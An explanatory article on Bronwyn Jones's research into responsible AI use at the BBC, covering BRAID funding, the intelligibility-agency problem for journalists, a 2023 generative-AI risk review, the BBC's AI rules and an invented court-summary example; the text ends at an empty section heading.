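# Bronwyn Jones's BRAID Research on Responsible AI at the BBC

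## Jones's position between the University of Edinburgh and the BBC

Bronwyn Jones is a social scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies how newsrooms use artificial intelligence (AI), above all those of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC). According to Edinburgh College of Art, the part of the university that lists her on its staff, she holds a doctorate in journalism and technology and worked for 15 years as a reporter in English, French and Italian, covering regional and international stories. She spent some of those years at the BBC. She is now Translational Fellow on Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a national research programme that the university leads. She is also Research Lead at the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures, which is hosted by BBC Research and Development (BBC R&D), the corporation's technology research department.

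Responsible AI means designing, buying and using AI in ways that respect stated values and leave identifiable people accountable. Jones studies what that requires in a newsroom, particularly whether journalists understand AI systems well enough to make their own decisions about them. She has worked for the BBC, collaborated with it and studied it, sometimes all in the same year, so readers need some care to separate her findings from her recommendations and from what the BBC then did.

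### Public service media and AI

Public service media are broadcasters and news organisations with a public remit. The British public pays for the BBC through an annual licence fee. Ideally, such organisations provide a news service strong enough to resist pressure from both government and market, though *'Public Service' and the Journalism Crisis* treats the BBC's claim to meet this ideal as part of a "heady narrative". In return for public money and independence, audiences expect accuracy, impartiality, universality (a service for everyone, including people advertisers would ignore) and some way of holding the broadcaster to account.

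Commercial publishers also care about accuracy and can buy the same software, but a public broadcaster exists to uphold these values, and AI can interfere with each of them. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request, can write a fluent but inaccurate summary of a story. This can affect a broadcaster even when someone else is using the AI. The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2025), interviewed a representative of a broadcaster that had given ChatGPT and other AI assistants access to its website only for a research test, which showed that the assistants could distort the broadcaster's content.

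Problems with impartiality are harder to see. PETRAS's *AI and Journalism* (2022), a set of briefing notes from one of Jones's earlier projects, lists bias, "black box" systems and value alignment among the concerns about newsroom AI. An impartial broadcaster must be able to explain why one story led the bulletin, or why a summary left out one side of a dispute. If those choices depend on statistical patterns that no editor can inspect, editors have to defend them without knowing the reasons for them.

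Personalisation may conflict with the principle of universality, because a system that picks stories to suit each user may give some people a less comprehensive news service than others. The BBC cannot easily avoid the technology altogether, since it has a mandate to innovate in the public interest. According to the Centre for Data, Culture & Society's *Public Service Media & AI*, the corporation has explored machine learning for personalisation, recommendations and automated content production, and must do so in line with its values.

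Jones's own work focuses most on accountability. In *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, Jones, Jones and Luger (2022) argue that the difficulty of understanding AI is especially acute for public service media, because complex and opaque systems can disrupt accountability, decision-making and professional judgement. The second Jones is Rhianne Jones of the BBC, and Ewa Luger is a professor of human-data interaction at Edinburgh. People who pay for a broadcaster can reasonably ask who made an editorial decision, and naming a software supplier does not adequately answer that question.

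Jatin Aythora, the director of BBC R&D, used similar language when he told Streaming Media that the BBC's use of AI should always be "responsible, ethical and in the public interest". Putting those aims into practice means making decisions about particular tools.

### From reporting to research

Jones's research on the BBC began before BRAID existed. Between September 2019 and May 2022, she and Luger worked on Intelligible Cloud and Edge AI (ICE-AI), a project partnered with the BBC. According to *Bronwyn Jones*, the Scottish AI Summit's speaker biography for a March 2023 event, she was still dividing her time between journalism for the BBC and research at Edinburgh's Institute for Design Informatics, while also working as a Translational Fellow. A University of Edinburgh talk biography from her time on BRAID says her BBC work included helping newsrooms navigate technological change.

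She was also a policy fellow at the UK government's Department for Culture, Media and Sport, where she researched the risks that generative AI poses for journalism and the public sphere. Her staff biographies show that this fellowship came before her two current posts but do not date it. They describe her as a former BBC journalist, so her work at the BBC moved from reporting to the Responsible Innovation Centre at some point after March 2023. The University of Edinburgh also lists a postdoctoral award from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and a junior fellowship at the Leuven Institute for Advanced Study in Belgium, dated November 2022.

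The Responsible Innovation Centre works to ensure that technology and innovation support the values and goals of public media. Jones is also a faculty associate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the Public Tech Media Lab's profile, *Bronwyn Jones*, describes the centre as her industry post and BRAID as her academic one. At the centre, she studies what AI means for journalism and how public service media might build and deploy data-driven technology that fits their values.

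In *Making news work*, Jones and Jones accurately call themselves "embedded practitioner-researchers". Being embedded gave Bronwyn Jones access to editorial, product and policy teams that an outside academic would struggle to get. But the BBC is also a partner in her research programme, the host of her second post and her former employer, and one of her regular co-authors works there. These ties are a reason to want outside evidence for any claim that the research changed the BBC, though they don't discredit the findings, many of which are unflattering to the corporation.

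### BRAID in 2026

BRAID aims to bring the arts, humanities and social sciences into work on responsible AI, and to connect academics with companies, policymakers and regulators working on the same problems. Luger directs it with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), pays for it. Its partners are BBC R&D and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI.

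Descriptions of BRAID differ on its length and budget, apparently because it grew. Edinburgh College of Art's *BRAID Bridging Responsible AI Divides* calls it a three-year programme, and the university's record of the original grant covers November 2022 to November 2025. By May 2024 the budget was £15.9 million, according to University of Surrey's *Leading PAI academic awarded prestigious fellowship to work on responsible AI* (2024). Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)* gives the same sum for a six-year programme ending in November 2028. Edinburgh Festival City's *New programme to support AI and access at the Edinburgh Festivals* (2026) puts the funding at over £18 million, and *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, which the funder, UKRI, updated in October 2026, gives the dates as October 2022 to May 2029.

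The BRAID programme is still awarding money. UKRI lists ten six-month scoping projects worth £2.2 million that began in February 2024, three-year demonstrator projects that began in January 2025, and seven UK–US collaborations from the same year. In September 2026 BRAID opened a new fellowship round worth £620,000, with applications due by 5 November. Applicants could bring their own partner or take up one of two industry challenges, which concerned heritage investment and visual effects rather than news, according to BRAID UK's *Open Opportunities*.

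BRAID's work still includes public media. On 26 November, Macapagal (2026) reported in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy at Ukraine's National Public Broadcasting* that BRAID-funded research had influenced a new AI strategy at Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. The Edinburgh Futures Institute, which hosts BRAID, published the article, and the claim about Suspilne doesn't show whether research influenced the BBC.

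### A Translational Fellow, not a BRAID Fellow

Jones belongs to the team that runs BRAID, where she leads the theme on AI, public media and democracy. Her job title is easily confused with the BRAID Fellowships, which are separate awards that researchers across the UK apply for. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI*, winners of the first round received funding for 12 or 18 months to work on a problem with an outside partner. That round produced 17 fellowships at a cost of £2.4 million. Carter's *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use* lists all 17 holders, and Jones is not among them.

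Two of the 17 had BBC R&D as their partner, which makes it easy to credit their work to her:

- Bahareh Heravi, of the University of Surrey, held the fellowship "Enhancing Responsible AI Literacy at BBC and beyond".
- Nick Bryan-Kinns, of the University of the Arts London, held "Explainable Generative AI in the BBC", on ways of making generative AI explainable to people doing creative work.

A third fellowship is even closer to Jones's subject. Kate Wright, a media scholar at Edinburgh, worked with the Public Media Alliance, an international association of public broadcasters, on how public media around the world use AI. According to the School of Social and Political Science's *SPS academic receives BRAID Fellowship to investigate the use of AI*, the project was to produce the first global map of the tools in use and of what different organisations take "responsible AI" to mean. Wright's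 34-page report came out in July 2025. Wright, Heravi and Jones shared one grant, a BRAID Flex award of £8,500 for work on responsible AI and public media, with Wright as principal investigator.

The number of fellowships has since risen to 25, by UKRI's count. Most of the increase probably comes from seven awards that BRAID made with the British Academy to place researchers in government departments. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* announced these awards.

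### What translational work involves

Translational work applies research to an organisation's practice and brings practical problems back into research. According to Jones's talk biography, theory and evidence should inform the systems that media organisations build, and practical conditions should inform academic debate.

Jones's first project at the BBC was ICE-AI, which involved about two years of research inside the corporation's editorial, product and policy teams. In *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project*, Luger and Jones (2022) reported that poor understanding of AI was a primary barrier to adopting it, and that this barrier arose at four levels: the system, the individual, the profession or organisation, and society. They also judged institutional readiness to be low. They therefore argued that better technical explanations would not be enough, and that newsrooms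 would need social interventions suited to their own legal, professional and ethical obligations.

In a follow-up project, Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA), the team took those findings back to the BBC between October 2022 and March 2023. They planned six workshops in which technologists and journalists would discuss scenarios of future AI to learn from each other. They also planned to work with policy and strategy staff on guidelines, and with BBC designers on teaching materials. As part of the project, Bronwyn and Rhianne Jones wrote *Futures Thinking with Journalists*, a 32-page resource pack that other news organisations can use.

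Jones also hosted workshops with Luger and Peter Bell, a colleague on the project, where scholars and industry practitioners met to identify which questions about AI and public service media most needed research. One need that stood out was to decide what the founding values of these institutions mean in a digital setting and how to build them into systems. Another was to involve the people who use a technology, citizens as well as journalists, in designing it. CFOM's *Upholding public service media's values in the AI age* (2025) similarly argues that journalists need to understand what is technically possible and engineers need to understand which values are at stake.

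It is unclear how much of this changed the BBC. The University of Edinburgh says PubVIA's work with policy teams was meant "to inform guidelines", which doesn't establish that any guideline changed. Luger and Jones go a little further for ICE-AI, listing the adoption of a strategy and the use of interventions "at the BBC and beyond" as impact. They name neither the strategy nor the interventions, so a reader can't check the claim against anything the BBC published.

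### Who paid for which work

Much of the research now associated with Jones's BRAID post began under earlier grants. These came mainly from PETRAS, a national research centre for the cybersecurity of internet-connected devices, which had its own funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). This is why the PubVIA plans mention voice assistants and living-room sensors as well as newsroom software.

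| Dates | Project | Funder | Jones's role | Outputs or activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2019 – May 2022 | ICE-AI | EPSRC, through PETRAS | Researcher, with Luger | Framework for explaining algorithms to experts (2021); *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (2022); briefing notes (2022) |
| Oct 2022 – March 2023 | PubVIA | EPSRC and PETRAS | Co-investigator | *Futures Thinking with Journalists* (2023); rapid review of generative AI risks (June 2023) |
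| From Nov 2022 | BRAID | AHRC | Researcher and Translational Fellow | Leadership of the public media theme |
| June 2025 – July 2026 | BRAID Flex | BRAID | Co-investigator | Preparatory workshops for further research (2025) |

Publication dates do not always show which of Jones's work belongs to BRAID. The review of generative AI risks appeared in June 2023, seven months into BRAID, but the university files it under PubVIA. Jones's best-known idea, the intelligibility–agency problem, predates BRAID. It is the claim that poor understanding of AI limits what journalists and public broadcasters can decide or change. She gave a talk on it in September 2022, two months before the BRAID grant began.

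Her later publications are harder to assign. While on BRAID she published a report on the risks of generative AI for journalism (December 2024), a book chapter on the intelligibility–agency problem (February 2025) and an article on action research at the BBC (August 2025). In action research, investigators work with participants to change a situation while studying it. The report covers the same subject as her DCMS fellowship, and the chapter develops an idea from the PETRAS years. BRAID gave her a post from which to write them, but publication during the programme doesn't show that BRAID funded the underlying research.

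## Whether journalists can understand and influence the AI they use

The intelligibility–agency problem is that journalists who don't understand AI have little say over it. Jones made this argument with Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger in a chapter of *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism* (University of Westminster Press, 2025), a collection edited by D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues. They based it on research at the BBC between 2020 and 2023.

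### What the two terms mean

Jones, Jones and Luger define intelligibility as "comprehension that enables intentional action", a stricter standard than the everyday sense of being understandable. It depends on the person as well as the system, so a tool may be intelligible to the engineer who maintains it but not to the producer who uses it every day.

Agency is the capacity to make practical and normative judgements among possible actions. A journalist makes a practical judgement when deciding whether a tool will save time on a story, and a normative one when deciding whether a public broadcaster should use it on that story. Groups can have agency too, for instance when a newsroom discusses a tool and agrees on how to treat it.

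Intelligibility is different from technical explainability, which means making a system show why it produced a given output, for example by listing the factors that most influenced it. Jones has also worked on explainability, co-authoring ICE-AI's framework for explaining algorithms to experts. But an explanation can be accurate and still not help a reporter decide what to do. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI and editorial authority (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), cites evidence that technical explanations can give people false confidence that they understand a system and lead them to rely on it too much.

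Training on a particular tool also covers less than intelligibility requires. Jones, Jones and Luger accept that newsrooms need such training, but they argue that it treats journalists only as users. A reporter can learn to operate a program without learning what it does badly, what data its makers used or who chose to buy it. They want a broader AI literacy, which the media scholars Mark Deuze and Charlie Beckett describe as including an appreciation of AI's normative side. Journalists need it to help choose and design tools, to use them well, and to report on AI in the rest of society.

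### The argument, step by step

The argument is that journalists cannot judge AI because the term is vague, the technology usually sits inside other software, and its workings are often opaque. They therefore cannot question it, change it or make an informed decision to refuse it.

Two kinds of newsroom tool help to test this. A transcription tool turns recorded speech into text, and a ranking tool sorts incoming material by how newsworthy it seems. The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* describes an Associated Press project in which KSAT-TV in Texas worked on automated transcripts and summaries of press conferences. In the same project, WFMZ-TV in Pennsylvania went through thousands of emails to train a tool to pick out good story pitches and add them to a coverage planner.

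"AI" is a vague term that covers speech recognition, chatbots, recommendation systems and much else, and even researchers disagree about what it includes. Jones, Jones and Luger write that most journalists' ideas of it mix robots from films with voice assistants and social media feeds. This vagueness hardly matters for transcription, because a reporter can notice that "fifteen" has come out as "fifty" without deciding whether the software counts as AI. It matters more with a ranking tool, because a reporter who thinks the list is in some neutral order has no reason to ask how the software produced it.

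AI is also hard to notice. Designers aim for interfaces that people can use without thinking about the models behind them. Someone who requests a transcript knows that a machine made it, but a list of pitches ranked by software can look like an ordinary inbox. The reporter sees the pitches near the top and may never learn about one that the software placed on the ninth page.

Opacity has several causes. Companies keep their models and data secret. Even the designers of deep neural networks and most large language models don't know precisely how the system reached an output. And most journalists lack the technical knowledge to understand the information that is available. All of this may apply to both the transcription tool and the ranking tool, but the reporter can still judge the transcript by playing the recording. Users can therefore judge an opaque tool's output if they have something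 independent to check it against. To check the ranking tool in the same way, they would have to read everything it put low on the list, which is the work the newsroom wanted to avoid.

The argument's final step, from judgement to influence, is its weakest. A reporter who finds errors in a transcript can correct them, warn colleagues or go back to typing up interviews by hand, but probably can't retrain the model, choose another supplier or decide where the company stores the audio. A reporter who discovered the ranking tool's criteria would know what to object to, but would still need someone with the authority to change them. Understanding is necessary for an informed choice about AI, but it doesn't give anyone the power to choose. The argument is therefore most convincing for tools whose mistakes nobody notices, and it also needs an account of who decides.

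### What the researchers did at the BBC

Jones and colleagues published the first study, *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, on 26 November 2022. They combined document analysis and observation with semi-structured interviews of 14 BBC journalists, and found that AI was becoming pervasive in BBC news production while journalists' understanding of it lagged behind. Interviewees filled the gaps with guesswork and imagination. They suspected that AI was all around them but couldn't point to examples in the tools they used.

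According to Jones and Jones, many journalists hoped that AI would be objective and would free them from repetitive tasks for more creative or investigative work. They also worried that it would introduce errors and bias, lack empathy and a sense of context, or make them redundant. These hopes and fears echoed common public narratives about AI, which is unsurprising given that the journalists had few concrete examples to reason from.

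Jones and colleagues concluded that the problem was sociocultural as well as technical, and recommended building AI literacy among individuals, organisations and the wider professional community. They also warned that poor understanding could limit journalists' ability to use AI responsibly, question its outputs or shape its role, and could weaken their reporting on the subject. Fourteen interviews can show that these journalists struggled to describe the AI around them, but not how often this led to a bad editorial decision, or whether colleagues who understood more had any more influence.

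The researchers wanted to change the newsroom as well as study it, so they also held three co-design workshops, each with six to ten BBC journalists. Jones and Jones say that they and the participants designed plausible futures and visual artefacts to explore what specific applications of AI would mean for the profession. Journalists may find it easier to discuss a concrete proposal for the newsdesk than AI in general.

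In six further workshops, people from industry and academia discussed subjects such as labour, law, inequality, ethics and generative AI. All nine sessions lasted between one and two hours. The researchers also had access to internal BBC documents, talked to the BBC's news and technology teams, and held a separate workshop on the risks of generative AI.

Bronwyn and Rhianne Jones reported on this work in a 2025 article in the journal *Journalism*. Their main finding, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, is that most journalists deal with AI as "users" of ready-made tools and end up as "observers" of what it does to their industry. Few help decide how newsroom technology develops, or whether to resist it. They identify the invisibility and abstractness of AI as a fundamental barrier that can lead journalists to disengage.

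According to the 2025 chapter on the workshops, journalists changed their minds about whether they could influence the technology only when they met for a purpose and had time to discuss it properly. In those sessions they used their editorial expertise to identify risks and possible uses, and related both to the BBC's public service priorities. The BBC already had working groups, forums and mailing lists on AI during the research period, but few journalists and editors on the ground took part, so making information available was evidently not enough.

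This is encouraging evidence for the method but fairly thin evidence for its effects. The same researchers ran the workshops and observed the change, which was a change in outlook. The chapter does not identify any tool that the BBC altered or abandoned as a result. The European Journalism Observatory's *Applying action research to journalism at the doctoral level* (2026) reports that Jones and Jones named three difficulties: measuring impact, finding long-term funding and keeping journalists interested. That essay, by a doctoral researcher who worked with community media in India, adds that participants who have known a researcher for a long time may be reluctant to criticise. The risk seems greater when the researcher is also a colleague.

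### Vocabulary, examples, time and joint groups

Jones, Jones and Luger propose several remedies, most of which address a particular part of the problem. One is a shared vocabulary, to deal with the vagueness of the term "AI". They suggest writing glossaries and pairing editorial staff with technologists so that each side learns the other's language. In her interview with The Journalist's Resource, Jones said newsrooms should distinguish between types of AI and make sure people understand the basics before moving on.

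They recommend making AI visible through explainers, case studies and workshops that examine high-risk applications in detail, using examples from news. For the ranking tool, an exercise might show journalists a day's rejected pitches and ask which ones they would have kept. That would give them some of the independent evidence they normally lack when they use the tool, without requiring anyone to understand its code.

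Journalists also need time during their shifts to learn about AI. The chapter suggests time off the rota for them to learn and share what they know, and new roles for people who could answer colleagues' questions about AI. Jones told The Journalist's Resource that support from newsroom leaders is essential because they can release reporters from their regular duties. She said journalists treat the sessions as a break from "the hamster wheel" of production.

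The last proposal is to set up long-term groups that include editorial and technical staff. Technologists told the researchers that getting journalists to adopt new tools was a core challenge, and that they were struggling to fit their products to editorial priorities. Journalists had the editorial knowledge these teams needed but felt too uncertain to offer it. Jones, Jones and Luger recommend involving journalists from the first ideas onwards, for example by showing them deliberately provocative prototypes and asking what they would find acceptable.

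None of these measures would reveal how a black-box system works. Better-informed journalists might ask a supplier sharper questions, but the supplier could still refuse to answer. The chapter therefore also calls for stronger AI governance, including records of where the organisation uses AI and clear lines of responsibility.

### How far the findings reach

All of this evidence comes from one unusual broadcaster, so it could be too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to other newsrooms. Besides BBC R&D, the corporation has a team called BBC News Labs, in which journalists work alongside software engineers. If BBC reporters felt excluded, those at poorer organisations might be worse off. But a reporter in a small newsroom may sit next to the person who buys the software, and the European Journalism Observatory essay suggests that smaller organisations are sometimes more open to participatory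 research than large, established ones.

The samples were small, and the findings are reported briefly. The 2025 chapter is largely conceptual, and its three authors say they draw high-level insights from their data without citing it directly. Readers therefore can't tell how many interviews support, for example, the claim that some journalists felt "underconfident and disenfranchised".

Two of the chapter's three authors disclose that they worked for the BBC at the time of writing. One led work on responsible innovation in BBC R&D, and the other was both a part-time BBC journalist and an academic researcher. BBC R&D and several public funders, including BRAID and PETRAS, supported the work. The chapter also includes a declaration of no competing interests, which is hard to reconcile with those disclosures. The authors do criticise the BBC, writing of "disempowered journalists" and "underprepared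 newsrooms", but they specialise in running workshops, which may incline them to conclude that newsrooms need more workshops.

The findings are also dated. The 2022 article came out four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of the 14 interviewees could have used it. The research continued into 2023, but that was still an early period of experimentation. According to the chapter, journalists' difficulties were particularly clear after ChatGPT's release, when its limitations were not yet widely known.

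More recent data show a big change. In *AI Adoption by UK Journalists*, a survey that the Reuters Institute published in 2025, 56% of journalists said they used AI professionally at least once a week, 27% used it less often, and only 16% had never used it for journalism. *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism*, a 2026 report from the NCTJ, the UK's journalism training council, found that all its participants were using AI, though most of their newsrooms were proceeding with what it calls "cautious innovation".

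Describing UK journalists in general as unable to name any AI in their work would therefore no longer be accurate. In the Reuters Institute survey, the most common use was transcription or captioning, which 49% of journalists used AI for at least monthly, followed by translation at 33% and grammar checking or copy-editing at 30%. These figures don't measure whether journalists understand the AI they use, although someone with the recording can check a transcript. They also include only the uses that respondents recognised, so a journalist who unknowingly relied on a ranking tool would not have reported it.

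### Whether participation gives journalists any authority

Even a well-informed journalist may have little power. In a 2026 review, Sorrentino and colleagues examined 209 records from journalism studies, human–computer interaction and research on fairness and accountability. They divide editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. They worry that AI can separate these parts, leaving journalists responsible for work they have less control over.

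Some authority moves to technology companies, and some moves to the software inside the newsroom without anyone deciding that it should. A language model can produce fluent copy in the house style, which makes it easy to assume that the text also meets the newsroom's standards. Under deadline pressure, rejecting or rewriting that copy can take more effort than starting from scratch, so the journalist ends up checking the model's draft. This complicates Jones's argument, since a journalist might understand the model's weaknesses and still accept its copy close to a deadline.

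Participation in design is one possible remedy, but Sorrentino and colleagues warn that it often changes little. They distinguish four levels of participation, in which an organisation consults people, includes them, collaborates with them or lets them own the system. At the lower levels, managers may ask for opinions after making the important choices and then use the consultation to justify those choices. Journalists at one broadcaster also have little influence over a general-purpose model that a company built for everyone, a limit known as the "participatory ceiling". Participation also takes time and effort, for which employers rarely compensate people.

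By this standard, the BBC workshops look modest. Journalists helped design imagined futures in sessions of at most two hours, and the chapter does not describe them having any power over what the BBC bought or built. WFMZ's newsroom arguably had more influence over its email tool, because its staff went through the training emails and so partly shaped which pitches the software would classify as good.

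Jones's work does contain a good reply. Sorrentino and colleagues think participation works best when it starts early, involves people collectively and has formal support. The chapter recommends much the same, with journalists involved throughout a tool's development, lasting groups instead of one-off consultations, and time off the rota to take part. It also says that AI will not be desirable for every task, and recommends that the BBC and similar organisations open pathways for "resistance, rejection, or discontinuation", which would make participation much harder to dismiss as a formality.

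But the chapter doesn't explain how such a refusal would work, including who could stop a tool, what evidence they would need and whether managers would have to follow the journalists' advice. It also accepts that better governance will not reverse the dominance of technology companies. The most persuasive evidence for the approach would be a documented case in which journalists objected to a tool and their broadcaster changed or withdrew it as a result.

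## From editorial risks to BBC rules and oversight

A journalist who objects to an AI tool is more likely to be heard if the broadcaster already has written limits on what such tools may do. The BBC began writing such rules before ChatGPT existed. Jones, working partly with the BBC, has described the risks that the rules are meant to control.

### Values, principles, rules and checks

Accuracy is a value, meaning something the BBC thinks matters. A principle turns a value into a general commitment, such as using AI only in the public's interest, which would rule out publishing fluent falsehoods. A rule is specific enough for someone to break, such as the BBC's ban on using generative AI for factual research. A check is something a person does to find mistakes, such as comparing an AI summary with the article line by line.

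A broadcaster may care about accuracy but have no rule about chatbots, or it may require a review that nobody on the night shift has time to do. In *Generative AI & Journalism*, Jones, Jones and Luger (2023) argued that values are hard to reduce to simple rules because journalists interpret them through experience and discussion. They also worried that news organisations couldn't find out enough about how companies built their AI systems to judge whether the systems suited those values.

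### The 2023 risk review

Jones, Jones and Luger published that review on 6 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, as a quick guide for journalists and newsroom leaders. They produced it with BBC R&D's responsible innovation team, drawing on existing research, workshops with BBC staff, and interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists. They left out the benefits of generative AI, so the review can't show whether a particular use is worthwhile overall.

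The review covers 19 risks in three categories. Editorial risks are breaches of professional standards, such as inaccuracy, plagiarism and bias. Legal risks include libel, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Societal risks build up more slowly and include job losses, large amounts of false information and the concentration of power in a few companies. One mistake can belong to all three categories. ChatGPT's claim that an Australian mayor had been to prison for bribery, for example, was false and possibly defamatory, and frequent mistakes like it could make people trust information less.

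Jones and colleagues traced fabrication to how developers train language models. The models learn to reproduce statistical patterns in huge amounts of internet text, and nothing in that process requires their output to be true. Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, tried using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write fact boxes. The broadcaster found invented numbers and wrongly connected facts in the boxes, which took longer to sub-edit than ones written by people.

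The models' output lacked sources for a similar reason, as developers had designed them to produce persuasive text rather than text readers could trace to its origins. When users asked for a reference, the model might invent one. ChatGPT invented a Guardian article so plausible that its supposed author checked the newspaper's archive for it. Jones and colleagues noted that this would make work harder for sub-editors, who are used to human mistakes and rely on reporters to have assessed their sources.

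Bias came from the training data. Developers wanted so much material that they included text and images nobody had vetted, some of it abusive or pornographic, and the models learned associations from it. A journalist of Asian heritage found that the portrait app Lensa sexualised her but showed her male colleagues as astronauts and explorers.

A data leak starts when a user, such as a reporter, pastes a confidential document into a chatbot. The text goes to the chatbot company's servers, and the reporter can't get it back. The company may use it to train a later model, which might then reproduce it for somebody else. Samsung employees had already leaked source code and notes from internal meetings by entering them into ChatGPT.

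### What has changed since 2023

The review's account of what models can do is out of date. Jones and colleagues wrote that language models were "only manipulating the form of language", which poorly describes the models of 2026. These can reason through long problems and search the web before answering. Many assistants also link to their sources, but a journalist still has to check that the linked page supports the claim. The risk of leaks has changed less, because it depends on where the text goes, not on how capable the model is.

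Tests of AI assistants in 2025 found that access to real news didn't prevent errors. In a test the BBC published early that year, about half the answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had problems. In *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer, the BBC's programme director for generative AI, listed factual errors, missing context and confusion between opinion and fact. He thought none of the four assistants was much better or worse than the others, although heise online's *BBC warns of erroneous AI news summaries* reported more errors from Copilot and Gemini.

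In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a further study, which tested other companies' AI assistants. According to *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026), the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, through faulty sourcing, invented details or outdated information. The study was not Jones's, and the 45% figure does not measure errors in the BBC's own AI summaries, which journalists check before publication. It applies to the assistants available in 2025, which companies have since updated or replaced.

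Jones returned to the risks in *Generative AI & Journalism* (Galanos and Jones, 2024), a report for the UK culture department written with Vassilis Galanos, a lecturer at the University of Stirling. They interviewed and surveyed a range of experts and found that generative AI was worsening many old problems, including weak business models, false information and declining trust. The experts strongly supported intervention, such as requiring more transparency from AI companies, setting new standards, teaching journalists and the public about AI, and providing more public funding.

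Expert opinion is good for identifying risks but can't show how often they occur. The report also extended the discussion beyond the newsroom to the news market, whose problems no BBC rule could fix. In an answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister credits the report to BRAID and confirms that the culture department gave the programme funding. This is stronger evidence of the report's connection to BRAID than its publication date.

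### How the BBC's rules developed

The BBC's earliest AI principles covered machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. BBC R&D published them in May 2021, but the BBC had been working with a set of such principles since about 2019, according to Jones's chapter in the collection edited by D'Arma and colleagues.

In October 2023 Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, announced another set of commitments in response to generative AI. The corporation would act in the best interests of the public, prioritise talent and creativity, and be open and transparent. These commitments are too general to settle whether a producer should use a particular tool. The following April, Archer described the BBC's practice more concretely to Fortune (2024): "Nothing we're doing at the minute is automation without a human."

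By early 2024 the BBC also had a full AI policy and accompanying guidance, which Jones and her co-authors saw as part of a move towards a more mandatory, risk-based approach. The BBC updated its guidance on generative AI in early 2025, then published new Editorial Guidelines that June. These replaced the 2019 edition on 1 September 2025 and included more on how programme-makers should use AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* (the topic is impartiality).

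The account below of the BBC's 2026 rules relies on secondary sources, mainly trade publications and interviews with BBC managers from 2025. These sources are good evidence of the BBC's general approach, but the exact wording of its guidance may have changed since.

### Approval, restrictions and disclosure

Approval happens at several levels. According to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, a steering group of about ten people from different divisions, chaired by Talfan Davies, oversees generative AI but doesn't decide on individual uses. "AI representatives" advise teams and commissioners. A producer who wants to use generative AI in a programme must declare it on the commissioning form and discuss it with the commissioner, who consults internal teams. It is less clear who approves a new tool for the newsroom.

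The main restriction bars staff from using generative AI to write news stories or do factual research. Rachel Jupp, the BBC's editorial executive for generative AI, told Broadcast that the technology sometimes produces biased, false or misleading information. Archer told Borchardt about a similar ban but said the BBC had approved some uses, including summaries and reformatting.

Two pilots from June 2025 show where the BBC draws this line. "At a glance" adds bullet-point summaries to selected stories, and Style Assist rewrites reports from the Local Democracy Reporting Service in the BBC's house style. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), journalists generate the summaries with a single approved prompt and must review and edit each one. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi reported in July 2026 that no AI-assisted story appears until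 a journalist has approved it, though their research used documents published through 2025. Journalists also check AI translations and the live text commentaries that AI produces from local radio football coverage.

Managers have described slightly different thresholds for telling audiences about AI use. The guidance quoted by IBC, a trade publication, requires any use of AI to create, present or distribute content to be "transparent and clear to the audience". Archer described a narrower threshold, saying that the BBC labels AI when people might otherwise be materially misled, and that news also discloses it when AI has significantly affected the content or its production, as in a translated article. Under Archer's version, a reporter who used AI to tidy an email would not need to tell anyone. The label is now a hexagon at the top of the content with the words "How we used AI".

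Between 2020 and 2023, Jones's team saw the BBC develop some of the oversight behind these rules, including an AI governance group and new roles such as a responsible data and AI manager. From 2022, BBC teams monitored which AI tools staff used and assessed the risks of internal and outside products. This work became harder as Microsoft and Google added generative AI to ordinary office software. A newsroom can start using AI through a software update without choosing a new tool, so a register that lists only purchases would not include it.

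### An AI summary of a court report

In an invented case, a Crown Court jury convicts a man of a stabbing outside a pub. His brother, charged over the same fight, will stand trial separately in the spring. A BBC reporter writes an accurate story about the conviction, and an editor wants three bullet points at the top.

The editor first assesses the risk. The editor may use AI here because it will only condense the reporter's work, but court stories carry particular risks, including libel and contempt of court, which the 2023 review by Jones and colleagues mentions. A summary that treated the brother as guilty could prejudice his trial. The editor therefore lets the tool process only the finished story, not the reporter's notes, which name a protected witness, and has a journalist who knows the law on court reporting check the summary.

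That journalist runs the approved prompt. The first bullet reads "Brothers guilty of pub stabbing", which is fluent but wrong, and the journalist corrects it. According to the third, the convicted man "admitted carrying a knife", but he had denied the prosecution's claim that he had one. The journalist has four more summaries to check, reads the bullet too quickly and approves it.

The BBC publishes the summary with its AI label and a note that a journalist checked it. Readers can see how the BBC made the bullet points, but that doesn't help them spot the false one. An hour later the man's solicitor complains. The editor corrects the bullet, adds a note explaining the mistake and makes sure the app no longer shows the old version.

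If the BBC kept a log of the prompt, the model, the original output and the reviewer's changes, the editor could see that the software introduced the error and the reviewer missed it. The editor could then search other court summaries for allegations misreported as admissions. The single prompt, the review and the label all follow published accounts of BBC practice. The log is closer to what Jones recommends, and the specialist reviewer is a precaution invented for this example.

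### Whether human review can keep up

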